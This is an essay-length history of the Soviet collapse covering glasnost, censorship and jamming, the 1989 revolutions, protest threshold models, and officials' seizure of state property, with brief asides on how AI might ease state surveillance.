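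A few people in the Soviet Union openly protested the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, and police arrested them. Most reform-minded officials stayed in their jobs and did not change their views. Anatoly Chernyaev, later Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, had worked on a communist journal in Prague and disapproved of the invasion, but he stayed in the Central Committee apparatus. Gorbachev, then a provincial official, defended the invasion in public. He later recalled visiting a factory in Brno in 1969, where the workers turned their backs on his delegation. When reporters asked his spokesman in 1987 how perestroika differed from the Prague Spring, he answered "nineteen years". For these men, the invasion had discredited the Soviet leadership more than the idea of reforming socialism.

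### Yurchak: the right words

Most Soviet citizens never faced a choice of that kind. *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (Yurchak, 2005) describes how they lived with the official ideology. Alexei Yurchak, a Russian-born anthropologist, collected diaries, letters and recollections from people who grew up between the 1950s and the 1980s. He drew on the philosophy of language, in which a statement can both describe the world, truly or falsely, and perform an act, as "I do" does at a wedding. Yurchak argued that after Stalin died, performing acts largely displaced describing the world as the function of official language. No one was left with the authority to rule in public on whether an ideological statement was correct, so writers protected themselves by copying phrases that had already appeared in print.

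At meetings of the Komsomol, the Party's youth league, everyone raised a hand when the chair asked who supported a resolution. The vote didn't show what members thought of the resolution, but it kept the local secretary out of trouble and left members free to do other things, including organising rock concerts. One of Yurchak's informants, a schoolgirl called Masha, wrote official prose so well that she often couldn't explain in her own words what she had written.

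Yurchak wanted to explain why people who had thought the system would last for ever were so unsurprised when it fell. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, reviewing his book in the London Review of Books (*Everything Was For Ever, Until It Was No More*), objected that a change in language could not have brought down a state by itself, and that perestroika was a deliberate intervention by Gorbachev. Yurchak replied that he had set out to explain why nobody expected the collapse, not what caused it. Platt and Nathans (2011), in *Socialist in Form, Indeterminate in Content*, thought he was too modest, since explaining what made the collapse possible is part of explaining its causes. They connected the detachment he described with absenteeism, drinking at work and indifference to the economy's faults. This is plausible, although people also had material reasons to work badly.

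### What officials and citizens still believed

Yurchak's account fits ordinary members better than it fits the people who wrote the texts. Humphrey (2008), in *The ‘Creative Bureaucrat’*, studied the memoirs of Georgii Smirnov, who rose from a poor Cossack village to be deputy head of the Central Committee's propaganda department. During the war, Smirnov dreamed that he was complaining to Stalin about elections with only one candidate. He and his colleagues later argued over the meaning of single words, at some risk to their careers. He lost these arguments under Brezhnev and fell ill, then returned as a speechwriter for Gorbachev, whose circle soon found him too communist. Humphrey argues that the ideas behind perestroika came from such arguments inside the Party, not from the youth culture that Yurchak describes.

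Other memoirs show men who had lost confidence in how the system worked but not in its purpose. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Georgian Party leader who became Gorbachev's foreign minister, recalled telling Gorbachev in the winter of 1984–85 that everything was rotten. Both men still wanted to save socialism. Such recollections warrant some caution. Yurchak cites research that found memoirs from the 1990s much more critical of Soviet life than diaries from the 1970s.

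In a small survey of the Moscow elite in June 1991, the American political scientist Judith Kullberg found that about three-quarters favoured some kind of capitalism and only about a tenth held communist or nationalist views. But the respondents had just lived through six years of failed reform, so the result is a poor guide to what they believed in 1985.

The wider public had moved less far from socialism. Yurchak objects to the idea that Soviet citizens saw it as a lie. Many of his informants despised the meetings and slogans but valued free hospitals, education and concern for the common good, and thought the system would work if someone removed the distortions. In a May 1991 Times Mirror Center survey of European Russia, 36% wanted a more democratic socialism and 10% wanted the old kind, while 17% chose capitalism on the American or German model and 23% preferred the Swedish version.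 "Ideological exhaustion" is a fair description of the official language and of many who had to write it, but it is too strong for the population as a whole.

### The machinery of control

The main censorship office, Glavlit, dated from 1922. Its regulations, which the underground bulletin A Chronicle of Current Events, in *The history of Soviet censorship, June ’70*, quoted, required "the preliminary examination of all works intended for publication", down to drawings and maps. By 1930 even theatre tickets needed a censor's approval. Libraries kept banned books, émigré writing and much foreign science in closed collections, and readers needed special permission to use them. Institutions locked up their photocopiers. Citizens could not go abroad without an exit visa, and few ever saw a Western country. Dissidents copied forbidden texts on typewriters, a few carbon copies at a time. (All this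 control took human readers and watchers, whom AI might now replace.)

Foreign radio was the largest gap in Soviet censorship. The Hoover Institution's *Discovering the Hidden Listener* (2007) draws on more than 50,000 interviews with Soviet citizens travelling abroad between 1972 and 1990. About a quarter of Soviet adults seem to have listened to a Western station in a typical week, and Party members listened about as often as everyone else. People allowed to travel were not a random sample, but the researchers adjusted for this, and later evidence from Soviet archives and surveys broadly matched their findings.

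The government responded by jamming the broadcasts with noise on the same frequencies. An American radio engineer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stop Jamming Radio Liberty 1st Time in 38 Years* estimated that the Soviet Union had 2,000 to 2,500 jammers. According to the Cold War Radio Museum, Moscow let Voice of America, the BBC and Deutsche Welle through from 1963 until the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and again from 1973 to 1980. But it jammed the Russian service of Radio Liberty, an American-funded station that concentrated on Soviet domestic affairs, without a break from 1953 to 1988.

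### Chernobyl and the press

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The government made no public statement until the evening of 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout, and then released only a few sentences. The May Day parade in Kiev, about 100 km away, went ahead. Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

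In an essay published by the Gorbachev Foundation (2006), Gorbachev called Chernobyl "perhaps the real cause" of the Soviet collapse, because the accident opened the way to much freer expression. He had an interest in saying so, since this explanation shifts some of the blame away from his reforms. He also denied any cover-up, but when an anti-nuclear website reprinted the essay as *Chernobyl, not Peristroika, Caused Soviet Union Collapse* (2012), the site's editors pointed readers to declassified documents that contradict his denial.

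Gorbachev had been calling for glasnost since before he took office, but Chernobyl probably made him more impatient. In *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster*, Zubok writes that he concluded the country was on the brink, and that in September he told colleagues Russians needed "a new Chernobyl" every day to wake them up. That summer, new editors backed by the Party leadership took charge of the magazine *Ogonyok*, the weekly *Moscow News* and the journal *Novy Mir*.

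Novels and memoirs that had been held back for decades then appeared in state journals. Yurchak reports that the circulation of most newspapers and literary journals jumped between 1987 and 1988, in some cases tenfold or more within a year. *Novy Mir* rose from under half a million copies in the mid-1980s to about 2.7 million in 1990. The weekly *Argumenty i Fakty* passed 30 million. Readers queued at kiosks at five in the morning, and friends subscribed to different journals so they could swap them.

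The contents were not always new to these readers. A woman named Inna told Yurchak that perestroika began for her when *Ogonyok* printed poems by Nikolai Gumilev, whose work had been out of print in the Soviet Union since the 1920s. She had already read them in handwritten copies, but she was astonished to find them in a state magazine. The language of the press was changing too. Murray (1991) noted in *Glasnost 1990* that journalists had drawn heavily on the Party's vocabulary before 1985. Now they used a much wider vocabulary, and the standard phrases that Yurchak's informants had repeated without thinking began to sound odd next to ordinary speech.

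From 25 May 1989, state television broadcast the first session of the new Congress of People's Deputies live for about two weeks. Viewers watched deputies attack the KGB, the war in Afghanistan and Gorbachev. So many people watched at work that the authorities moved later parliamentary broadcasts to the evening.

The press law of June 1990 formally banned censorship and allowed private citizens to found newspapers. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Soviet Press Law* (1990) reported that the law also made leakers of secrets responsible rather than the newspapers that printed them, and forbade officials to make journalists write against their convictions. The Party was already in deep trouble when the law took effect that August, but Goble (2015) infers from its collapse a year later that authoritarian regimes cannot survive long without censorship. Goble also quotes a Russian commentator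 who says Vladimir Putin has not needed to check material before publication because he has laws that let him close any outlet.

### Had control failed, or did the leaders lift it?

New technology had made control harder. Soviet factories were producing short-wave radios and tape recorders in quantity, and Western music spread across the country on home-made tapes. Moscow stopped jamming Radio Liberty in November 1988 without giving a reason, and the explanations offered at the time were guesses. An American broadcasting official suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Surprise Action Seen as Good-Will Gesture* that cassettes had made it impossible to seal off a country, so jamming was no longer worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Another had heard from Soviet officials that jamming made them look foolish.

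The audience figures suggest that jamming still kept many Soviet listeners away from Radio Liberty, the station that covered Soviet politics most closely, though not from foreign radio altogether. Radio Liberty reached about 10% of Soviet adults a week in 1985, according to the Hoover Institution, and 15–16% once listeners could hear it clearly. The share who listened to any Western station stayed at about a quarter throughout. Growing interest in politics may also explain part of Radio Liberty's later rise.

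The way jamming ended also suggests that the government stopped as a matter of policy, not because it thought jamming was hopeless. It stopped jamming the BBC first, in January 1987, then Voice of America, and Radio Liberty last, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Glasnost Came to the Soviet Airwaves* recounts. When it stopped jamming Voice of America, it turned two of the jamming transmitters against other American stations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere*.

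Between 1986 and 1988 the Soviet leadership could have kept most of its controls but decided not to, and the press is the clearest case. Typists with carbon paper could never have put a banned novel into millions of homes. That required state presses, paper and post, which the government could have withheld. According to the Russian site opentextnn.ru, the government cut the budget and staff of Glavlit, the censorship agency, from late 1986 and put some of the censors to work opening the closed library collections. Technology may still have influenced the choice, because a country that locked up its photocopiers would struggle with personal computers.

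It is much less clear that Gorbachev could have restored press controls later. In October 1989 he told Vladislav Starkov, the editor of *Argumenty i Fakty*, to resign after the paper published a ranking of deputies' popularity that he disliked. Starkov refused and kept his job. In January 1991, after newspapers reported that Soviet troops had killed civilians in Lithuania, Gorbachev proposed suspending the press law but backed down when deputies objected.

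### The Party's past

Gorbachev at first wanted to expose Stalin to save Lenin's reputation. In November 1987 he called Stalin's guilt enormous and unforgivable but still defended the collectivisation of farming. *Civic Culture*, a study of Russian public opinion, points out that blaming Stalin suited nearly everyone because it spared the political institutions. The share of citizens who named Stalin and his legacy as the main cause of the country's problems rose from 13% in 1988 to 35% in 1989.

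But Lenin had founded the secret police and the first camps, and writers soon said so in print. In 1989 a Moscow journal published Vasily Grossman's *Everything Flows*, which traces Stalin's tyranny back to Lenin, and *Novy Mir* began to serialise Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*. Schools had cancelled their history examinations in 1988 because the textbooks were no longer credible.

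Some disclosures had legal consequences. In December 1989 the Congress condemned the secret protocols of 1939, in which Stalin and Hitler had divided Eastern Europe. Soviet officials had denied for decades that the protocols existed, and maintained that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined the Soviet Union voluntarily. National movements in all three could now cite Moscow's admission to argue that their countries had never lawfully belonged to the Soviet Union. In April 1990 the Soviet government admitted that Stalin's police had murdered thousands of Polish officers in 1940, a crime it had blamed on the Germans.

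An elected government can survive the exposure of its predecessors' crimes, because it doesn't claim to rule on the strength of their record. The Communist Party did. It had never won a contested national election, and it justified its monopoly by saying that it had been right since 1917. Each admission weakened that justification, even for people who still wanted socialism. (China's leaders later campaigned against such criticism of the past as "historical nihilism".)

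Moscow polls in a Soviet document hosted by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified files, show how fast the Party's standing fell. Before the Party conference in the summer of 1988, only 3% of respondents expected its authority to decline in the long run. Just afterwards, 17% said it was declining, and a year later 70% said confidence in the Party was falling. The questions were not identical, and goods such as soap were running short in the same months, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from revelations about Soviet history and how much from the shortages. Around 1991, the Party and its allies still had support from a little over 30% of Muscovites, more than any of the new parties, according to Green Left's *Soviet polls reveal changing moods*.

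## Eastern Europe in 1989 and the decision not to use force

The communist parties of Eastern Europe had a weaker claim to rule than the Soviet party, because most of them owed their power to the Soviet army. Between June and December 1989 communist rule broke down in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania. Only the Romanian government killed large numbers of people trying to prevent it.

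### How the bloc fell

The changes began in Poland, where price rises had set off strikes in 1988. In February 1989 the government opened talks with Solidarity, which it had suppressed under martial law in December 1981. The two sides agreed to reserve 65% of the seats in the lower house for the Communists and their allies, and to hold free elections for the rest and for a new Senate. Solidarity won every lower-house seat it was allowed to contest. Blanton describes a Politburo meeting at which a young official, Aleksander Kwaśniewski, said that even Party members had been crossing out the Party's candidates. Two small parties that had always voted with the Communists then changed sides, which gave Solidarity a majority.

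In May Hungary began to take down its border fence with Austria, partly because replacing the worn-out alarm system would have cost hard currency. On 11 September Hungary let East Germans cross freely, and tens of thousands left within weeks. The exodus encouraged protest inside East Germany, and on 18 October the Politburo replaced Erich Honecker with Egon Krenz. On 9 November the Politburo's spokesman, Günter Schabowski, announced new travel rules at a press conference and, unsure when they began, said they took effect "immediately". Crowds went to the Berlin crossings, and border officers without clear orders opened the gates.

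On 10 November Bulgaria's Party leaders removed Todor Zhivkov, who had ruled since 1954. In Prague the police beat student marchers on 17 November. Ten days later Czechoslovakia held a general strike. By the end of the year its president was Václav Havel, a playwright who had been in prison that spring.

### Debts to the West

In the 1970s, East European governments borrowed from Western banks to buy modern machinery, and planned to repay the loans by exporting what the machines made. Their exports sold badly, and interest rates rose steeply after 1979, so they took out new loans to pay off the old ones. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), Stephen Kotkin and Jan Gross compare the fall of these governments to a run on an insolvent bank.

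Poland owed about $1 billion in 1971, $25 billion in 1980 and $40 billion in 1989. Much of the increase after 1980 was unpaid interest, because Western governments had cut off new credit after martial law. In *The Triumph of Broken Promises* (2022), Fritz Bartel argues that paying the creditors meant breaking promises of cheap food and secure jobs, and that communist governments lacked the legitimacy to do it. The Polish government asked voters to approve painful reforms in a November 1987 referendum and failed to get enough votes. In Bartel's account, the government turned to Solidarity partly to share the blame for austerity.

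In late October 1989 East Germany's planning chief, Gerhard Schürer, told the Politburo that the country's hard-currency debt had grown from 2 billion West German marks in 1970 to 49 billion, or about $26 billion. Just stopping its growth, he said, would mean cutting living standards by 25–30% the next year. The West German central bank later put the net debt at only about 20 billion marks, because Schürer had left out reserves held by a secretive trading agency. East Germany's leaders therefore thought they were closer to default than they were.

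Debt discouraged repression, since a government that shot demonstrators could expect Western lenders to stop lending. Romania is a rough test of this argument. Its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had repaid almost all of the foreign debt by April 1989 by exporting food and rationing heat at home. He had few creditors left to offend, and he ordered his troops to shoot. But his government fell too, so debt better explains why the other governments bargained than why they lost power.

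### Kuran's thresholds

The speed of these events surprised even the protesters. The economist Timur Kuran had presented a theory of such surprises in March 1988, using the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions as cases. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, reports that Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution, privately doubted in spring 1978 that the Shah would fall.

In Kuran's model, people who dislike the government choose between saying so and pretending to support it. They lose some self-respect by pretending. The government and the opposition also reward their public supporters, and each can reward them better as it grows. Nobody joins the opposition to bring the government down, since one more protester hardly affects the outcome.

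Suppose each side's rewards are worth 10 points multiplied by its share of the population, and honesty is worth 6 points to a woman who hates the government. If a share S of the population is protesting, she gets 10S + 6 by joining and 10(1 − S) by staying quiet. These are equal when S is 0.2, so she joins once more than a fifth of the population is protesting. If a new outrage makes honesty worth 8 points to her, that share falls to a tenth. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had called such a tipping point a threshold, using the example of a riot, where the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

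Three hypothetical towns have ten people each. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before he or she joins.

| Town | Thresholds | Average | Protesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| C | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 | 1 |

In town A, one of ten people protests alone because each of the others is waiting for at least two people to be protesting. Town B is the same, except that one person there is willing to join a single protester. Once she does, a third person joins them, and soon all ten are in the street. The people of town C are far more willing to protest than those of town B, but the protest there doesn't spread because nobody will be the second to join.

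A secret police force that knew the average mood of each town would therefore worry about the wrong town. The model doesn't help anyone predict a revolution, because nobody can measure thresholds in advance, and afterwards some set of thresholds will fit almost any outcome. It may explain why Poland's path was different, since nobody has to go first in a secret ballot and the voters could show what they thought all at once.

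### The Monday marches in Leipzig

East Germans had no such ballot. In Leipzig, a small congregation had met at St Nicholas' Church on Mondays since the early 1980s to pray for peace, and in September 1989 the meetings turned into demonstrations. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* gives the turnout for 4 September. The next two figures are from Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* and the museum's page on 2 October. The rest are commonly cited estimates and are much rougher.

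| Date (1989) | Marchers |
|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 |
| 2 October | up to 20,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 16 October | about 120,000 |
| 23 October | about 250,000 |
| 6 November | about 400,000 |

A threshold model fits this growth well, since each march made the next one look safer. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann put more weight on what people learned from the turnout. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), she studied 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991. She argued that turnout showed people how bad the government was, which they had only partly known from their own experience. A larger crowd than expected gave them new information, especially if it included moderates who had never protested before.

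Lohmann argues that the marches later died away because each one revealed less that was new. Safety alone would not explain the decline, because marching was safest after the government had given way. But many people may have stopped marching because they had got what they wanted.

### What Moscow told its allies

Soviet tanks had put down uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and people's threshold for joining a protest depended partly on whether they expected the tanks to return. In December 1981 the Soviet leaders had privately decided not to send troops to Poland, even if Solidarity took power, but the Poles did not know this. In November 1986 Gorbachev told the bloc's leaders in Moscow that each party was responsible for its own country, but few of them seem to have taken him literally.

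In March 1989 Gorbachev told visiting Hungarian leaders that military intervention should be "precluded in the future". According to the Hungarian record that Blanton quotes, he also set "the safekeeping of socialism" as a limit, but did not say what would happen to anyone who crossed it. In August he accepted a Polish government led by Solidarity. On 25 October his spokesman, Gennadii Gerasimov, joked that the "Frank Sinatra Doctrine" was now in force, a reference to the song "My Way".

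People outside government stopped expecting Soviet intervention at very different times. The Solidarity activist Zbigniew Bujak stopped expecting an invasion when Brezhnev died in 1982. Czechoslovak dissidents still feared Soviet intervention in November 1989, after the Berlin Wall had opened.

Gorbachev had practical reasons for restraint, since an invasion would have wrecked his arms agreements and his hopes of Western credit. Many of his advisers had also been ashamed of the invasion of Czechoslovakia since it happened in 1968, and his adviser Chernyaev welcomed the fall of the Berlin Wall in his diary. But this restraint did not always hold inside the Soviet Union. In April 1989, Soviet soldiers killed about 20 people while breaking up a demonstration in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, though Gorbachev denied having ordered it.

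### Leipzig, 9 October

Without Soviet help, the East German leaders had to rely on their own forces. According to the Museum in der Runden Ecke, the Leipzig police used batons, dogs and a water cannon against a crowd of about 4,000 on 7 October. The authorities openly threatened to use firearms on Monday, 9 October. Hospitals stocked up on blood, and the army brought in tanks. Krenz had praised the Chinese government for crushing the protests in Beijing that June, and many people in Leipzig expected the same treatment.

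The secret police expected 30,000 marchers, according to Rappler (2014), and 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting for them. About 70,000 marchers came, nearly nine for every officer. Three local Party secretaries had joined the conductor Kurt Masur and others in a public appeal for calm, and the marchers stayed peaceful.

The police chief suggested pulling back. Honecker was unavailable, so the acting district Party leader, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Krenz to ask whether to go ahead with the plan to break up the march at the main railway station. Hackenberg had already ordered the forces not to act against the marchers unless they attacked. According to Chronik der Mauer, a documentary site on the Berlin Wall, the march had passed the station before Krenz decided.

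Schneider writes in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* that nobody has established whether there was an order to shoot, so Leipzig is not a clear case of men disobeying one. The government had prepared for violence but left the decision to local officials, who faced a crowd more than twice as large as they had planned for. Four days later Honecker signed an order forbidding the use of firearms against demonstrators.

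The Czechoslovak leaders chose more deliberately. Their defence minister, Milan Václavík, told them on 24 November that the army was ready, and they decided not to use it.

### Why the Romanian army changed sides

Ceaușescu was willing to have protesters shot. On 15 December parishioners in Timișoara, a city near the Hungarian border, gathered to stop the eviction of their pastor, László Tőkés. Two days later the protest had spread across the city, and Ceaușescu rebuked his ministers for sending out soldiers without live ammunition. Government forces killed nearly a hundred people that day, according to *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution* (Hall, 2000).

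Party officials then toured the factories to say that drunks and fascists had rioted. Many workers learned from these talks how serious the violence had been, and began to form strike committees. Ceaușescu made a similar mistake on 21 December, when he addressed a rally in Bucharest on live national television and people in the crowd began to shout "Timișoara". Producers took almost three minutes to cut the broadcast, and by then viewers across the country had seen him falter and could assume that others had seen it too.

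The army had fired on protesters in Timișoara and did so again in Bucharest that night. The next morning state television announced that the defence minister, Vasile Milea, was a traitor and had killed himself. Hall believes that Ceaușescu's secret police had shot him, though Romanian investigators concluded in 2005 that it was suicide. Either way, every officer now knew that the high command might have turned against Ceaușescu. Milea's replacement, Victor Stănculescu, ordered the troops back to barracks, and Ceaușescu fled by helicopter. A firing squad shot him and his wife on 25 December.

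Hall points out that members of a government also act on what they expect others to do. An officer who refuses to fire while the rest of the army obeys can expect a court martial, but one who fires when the rest of the army is about to stop may be tried for it later. Milea's death and Stănculescu's order gave thousands of soldiers the same reason to stop on the same morning. More than 1,100 people died in the revolution, most of them in confused fighting after Ceaușescu fled.

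### Beijing, 4 June

On the day of Poland's election, the Chinese army killed people on its way through Beijing to clear protesters from Tiananmen Square. China's leaders had declared martial law two weeks earlier, but crowds had blocked the roads and the first troops had withdrawn.

Some officers refused to take part. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, would not lead his soldiers against the protesters on an oral order, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison. His army entered Beijing under other officers and did much of the killing. The commanders of the 28th Group Army let their column stall among angry crowds on 4 June and later lost their posts. Estimates of the number killed range from a few hundred to several thousand.

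Soldiers' refusal to use force did not spread in Beijing as it did in Bucharest. Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, was a civil war veteran with great personal authority over the generals. The leadership had also brought in perhaps 200,000 soldiers from different parts of the country, so it could go ahead even if one army held back. Neither Ceaușescu nor the leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow had comparable support among their generals. But Deng still needed thousands of soldiers who were willing to fire. Automated police and soldiers might remove that need.

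## Officials, property and the break-up of the Soviet state, 1988–1991

China's leaders kept control in 1989 because enough officers and officials carried out their orders. By 1991, Soviet leaders could no longer count on that obedience. Managers and local officials were taking over the property they ran, the republics were withholding taxes from the central government, and in August the soldiers who were supposed to rescue that government held back.

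### Control without ownership

Nobody could fill an important post in government, industry, the media or education without the Communist Party's approval. The Party kept lists of these posts, and the people who held them were known as the nomenklatura. Snegovaya (2023), in *Why Russia's Democracy Never Began*, estimates that they and their families numbered no more than about three million, or roughly 1% of the population.

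According to Walder (1994), Party organisations held property rights over the economy in practice, since they decided production, investment, incomes and careers. But an individual official could not sell a factory, borrow against it or leave it to his children, and his access to special shops and clinics depended on his job. Leon Trotsky, the exiled revolutionary, predicted in 1936 that officials would eventually want real ownership, because a privilege is worth much less to people who cannot pass it on.

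### How control became property

The enterprise and cooperative laws of 1987 and 1988 gave them an opportunity. Cooperatives attached to state factories could turn bank balances into cash and profit from the gap between state and market prices. Suppose a refinery has to sell fuel at a state price of 50 roubles a tonne, and private buyers will pay 250 (both figures are invented). The director sells 1,000 tonnes to a cooperative that his son-in-law runs. The refinery receives 50,000 roubles, as the rules require, and the cooperative makes 200,000 by reselling the fuel.

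The political scientist Steven Solnick recounts in *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China* (1996) that the April 1987 congress of the Komsomol youth league gave local branches more control over their own money, beginning with an experiment in 56 large branches. By 1989 the budgets of the league's various levels were almost completely separate. Komsomol officials also set up youth centres that did technical work for factories and could take payment in cash. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a Komsomol official at a Moscow chemistry institute, built one of these centres into Menatep, a bank that later acquired the oil company Yukos.

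Some ministries became companies. In 1989 the Ministry of the Gas Industry became a state concern called Gazprom, and the minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, became its chairman. Three years later he was prime minister of Russia. Ministries and large enterprises also founded banks, and by the end of 1991 there were well over a thousand. A bank let its founders decide who received cheap state credit. When prices were rising fast, borrowers repaid only a small part of the real value of these loans.

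The Party also tried to hide money by moving it into businesses beyond the reach of a future government, according to Central Committee documents that Solnick cites. He adds that nobody may ever learn what happened to the assets of the Party's regional branches.

The American economists Simon Johnson and Heidi Kroll called these manoeuvres "spontaneous privatization" in 1991. In Poland and Hungary, where officials did the same, people called it nomenklatura privatisation. The state still owned nearly all the large factories when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and the great fortunes came mostly from the sales of the following years. But many officials already had some private income, or could see how they might get it.

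### Solnick's bank run

Solnick argued that Soviet organisations broke down in a way similar to a bank run. A sound bank can fail if enough depositors believe it will, because the last to withdraw may get nothing. In his account, once officials saw colleagues taking assets and getting away with it, they began to think it foolish to stay loyal.

Suppose an official who stays loyal gets a career worth 100 points if his organisation survives and nothing if it collapses. If he takes the assets he manages, he gains 60 points, but he loses 100 if his superiors catch him.

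- With a 50% chance of getting caught, taking the assets is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20. He stays loyal even if he is sure that the organisation is finished.
- With a 10% chance, it is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44. He takes the assets if he thinks the chance of collapse is above 56%.

The officials were like depositors in a bank run, except that they had no right to what they took. Each one who took state assets made collapse more likely and made the next official harder to catch, because investigators could pursue only so many cases. AI might let a government watch far more officials at once.

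China had given its local officials more economic freedom than Gorbachev gave his, so decentralisation alone does not explain the Soviet breakdown. Solnick argues that Beijing kept its ability to monitor officials and its reputation for punishing them. It could still replace provincial leaders, and its share of tax revenue settled at about 30% after 1987. Chinese officials also had less reason to steal, because they could profit from new rural firms that were partly private and partly under local government control. The Soviet party would have had more trouble offering its officials the same opportunity, because heavy industry made up far more of the Soviet economy and a steelworks is much harder to start than a village workshop.

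The model fits the Komsomol best, because the Komsomol's assets were largely money and its officials had to leave at a certain age anyway. It explains less about the army, which had plenty to steal but stayed together until the state was gone.

### How much of the old elite survived

Olga Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White's *From Soviet Nomenklatura to Russian Elite* (1996) found that about three-quarters of President Boris Yeltsin's inner circle and ministers had come from the Soviet nomenklatura, along with 82% of regional leaders and 61% of the business elite. The share among regional elites declined slowly, from 78% in 1992 to 66% a decade later, according to a later study by Kryshtanovskaya that Snegovaya cites.

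Snegovaya and Petrov (2022) found in *Long Soviet shadows* that about 60% of the elite under Vladimir Putin, the 100 or so most powerful people, had nomenklatura origins. As they explain in The Insider's *They are from the Soviet Union*, they counted anyone who was climbing the nomenklatura ladder when the Soviet Union collapsed or who had a parent in the nomenklatura. Most of these ties were to its middle and lower ranks. Security service and military officers, who get more attention, made up only 30–37% of the elite.

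Comparing the 60% with 1% of the population is misleading because almost every responsible job in the Soviet Union was on the Party's lists, so any Russian government of experienced people would have included many former members. Comparing countries is more useful. The Insider gives estimates for 1993 in which former Party members made up 80% of the political elite in Russia, 67% in Latvia, 44% in Estonia and less than a third in Poland and Hungary. Russia kept more of its old officials than its neighbours, although Party membership is a much looser test than a nomenklatura post.

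Most of the people at the very top lost their positions. *New Top Elites for Old in Russian Politics* (1999) compared 135 leading figures of late 1988 with 98 in 1996 and found that hardly any had moved directly from one group to the other. Most of the new leaders had held fairly senior jobs one level down. Lane (1997), in *Transition under Eltsin*, objected to this kind of comparison, arguing that the nomenklatura was never a united group and that its members' beliefs matter more than where they came from.

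Officials did not fully solve the problem of inheritance either. Meduza's *New investigation reveals how the Putin regime reproduces itself through ruling dynasties* (2025) reports that 76% of the 1,329 senior Russian officials whom the investigative outlet Proekt studied that year had relatives employed in the public sector. Proekt described the officials as a hereditary aristocracy. The Moscow Times opinion piece *The Truth About Kremlin Elite Nepotism Isn't So Simple* (2025) replies that most of those with nomenklatura ancestors descend from minor officials, and that their families' positions still depend on the ruler. The relatives of former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, for example, prospered until Putin tired of him.

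### Did officials want the collapse?

The American economist David Kotz and the journalist Fred Weir argued in *Revolution from Above* (1997) that the Soviet elite ended the system on purpose. In their view, most officials by the late 1980s cared about their careers rather than communism. They saw that their counterparts in the West were far richer and could pass their wealth to their children. When Yeltsin offered a quick route to capitalism, these officials backed him. The support for capitalism that Kullberg found among the Moscow elite in June 1991 fits this account.

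In 1990, a Russian newspaper columnist suspected that officials were offering the democrats such a deal. American Affairs quotes him as saying that the officials would retreat "safely and with full pockets" and would not jail or shoot anyone.

But the survival of so many officials doesn't show that they planned the collapse. The order of events suggests that most of them were reacting to changes around them. Gorbachev and his advisers wrote the laws that made private gain possible, and the large-scale taking of assets followed. In August 1991, the men with the most power tried to save the Soviet state and went to prison for it. Factory directors also had reason to fear a break-up, because their suppliers were often in other republics.

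Kotz and Weir are more convincing about why so few officials resisted. By 1991 a manager with a cooperative or a bank could expect to do well under whatever government came next, while anyone who defended the Soviet Union risked his future for a state that might not last the year. Officials in the republics had even less reason to defend it, since they could become the leaders of independent countries.

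### The republics claim sovereignty

On paper, the Soviet Union was a voluntary federation of fifteen national republics, each with its own legislature, ministries and constitutional right to secede. The republics could not use that right in practice as long as the Party gave the orders in all fifteen. When the Party stopped giving those orders, every republic already had most of the institutions of a state.

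Estonia declared itself sovereign, though not yet independent, on 16 November 1988. This meant that Estonian law would override Soviet law. The legislature also claimed the republic's land, minerals and industry. Lithuania declared full independence in March 1990. By the end of that year all fifteen republics had made some declaration of sovereignty.

The American political scientist Mark Beissinger catalogued thousands of demonstrations for his book *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002) and argued that national movements spread by example. Estonians and Latvians had strong national identities and recent memories of independence, and their success showed others that protest could work. Movements that would probably have failed alone, such as Moldova's, could then copy Estonian and Latvian methods and demands while Moscow was busy elsewhere. Beissinger saw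 nationalism as both a cause and a result of the central government's weakness. His argument works less well for Central Asia, where mass movements for independence were weak and Party leaders wanted to stay in the union until it disappeared.

The republics' budgets followed the logic of Solnick's bank run, because a republic that paid its full share of tax to Moscow was subsidising those that did not. The Soviet government eventually approved a budget for 1991, but its revenue forecasts proved worthless.

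### Yeltsin against Gorbachev

In 1985 Gorbachev put Yeltsin, a regional Party leader from the Urals, in charge of the Moscow Party organisation. In October 1987 Yeltsin criticised the slow pace of reform in front of the Central Committee, and Gorbachev dismissed him soon afterwards. Under the old system that would have ended his career. But Moscow's voters elected him to the new Soviet legislature by a huge majority in March 1989, and Russia's legislature elected him chairman in May 1990.

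Russia had about half of the Soviet population and most of the oil and gas, so Yeltsin could defeat Gorbachev by removing Russia from Soviet control. On 12 June 1990 the Russian legislature declared sovereignty by 907 votes to 13. Communist candidates had won 86% of its seats that spring, so most of the votes for sovereignty came from Communists. In *Perestroika's Demise*, Hahn (2015) dates the start of a "creeping revolution from above" to this declaration, because Russia then began to claim the Soviet institutions and property on its territory. Some enterprises switched to Russian jurisdiction in return for lower taxes.

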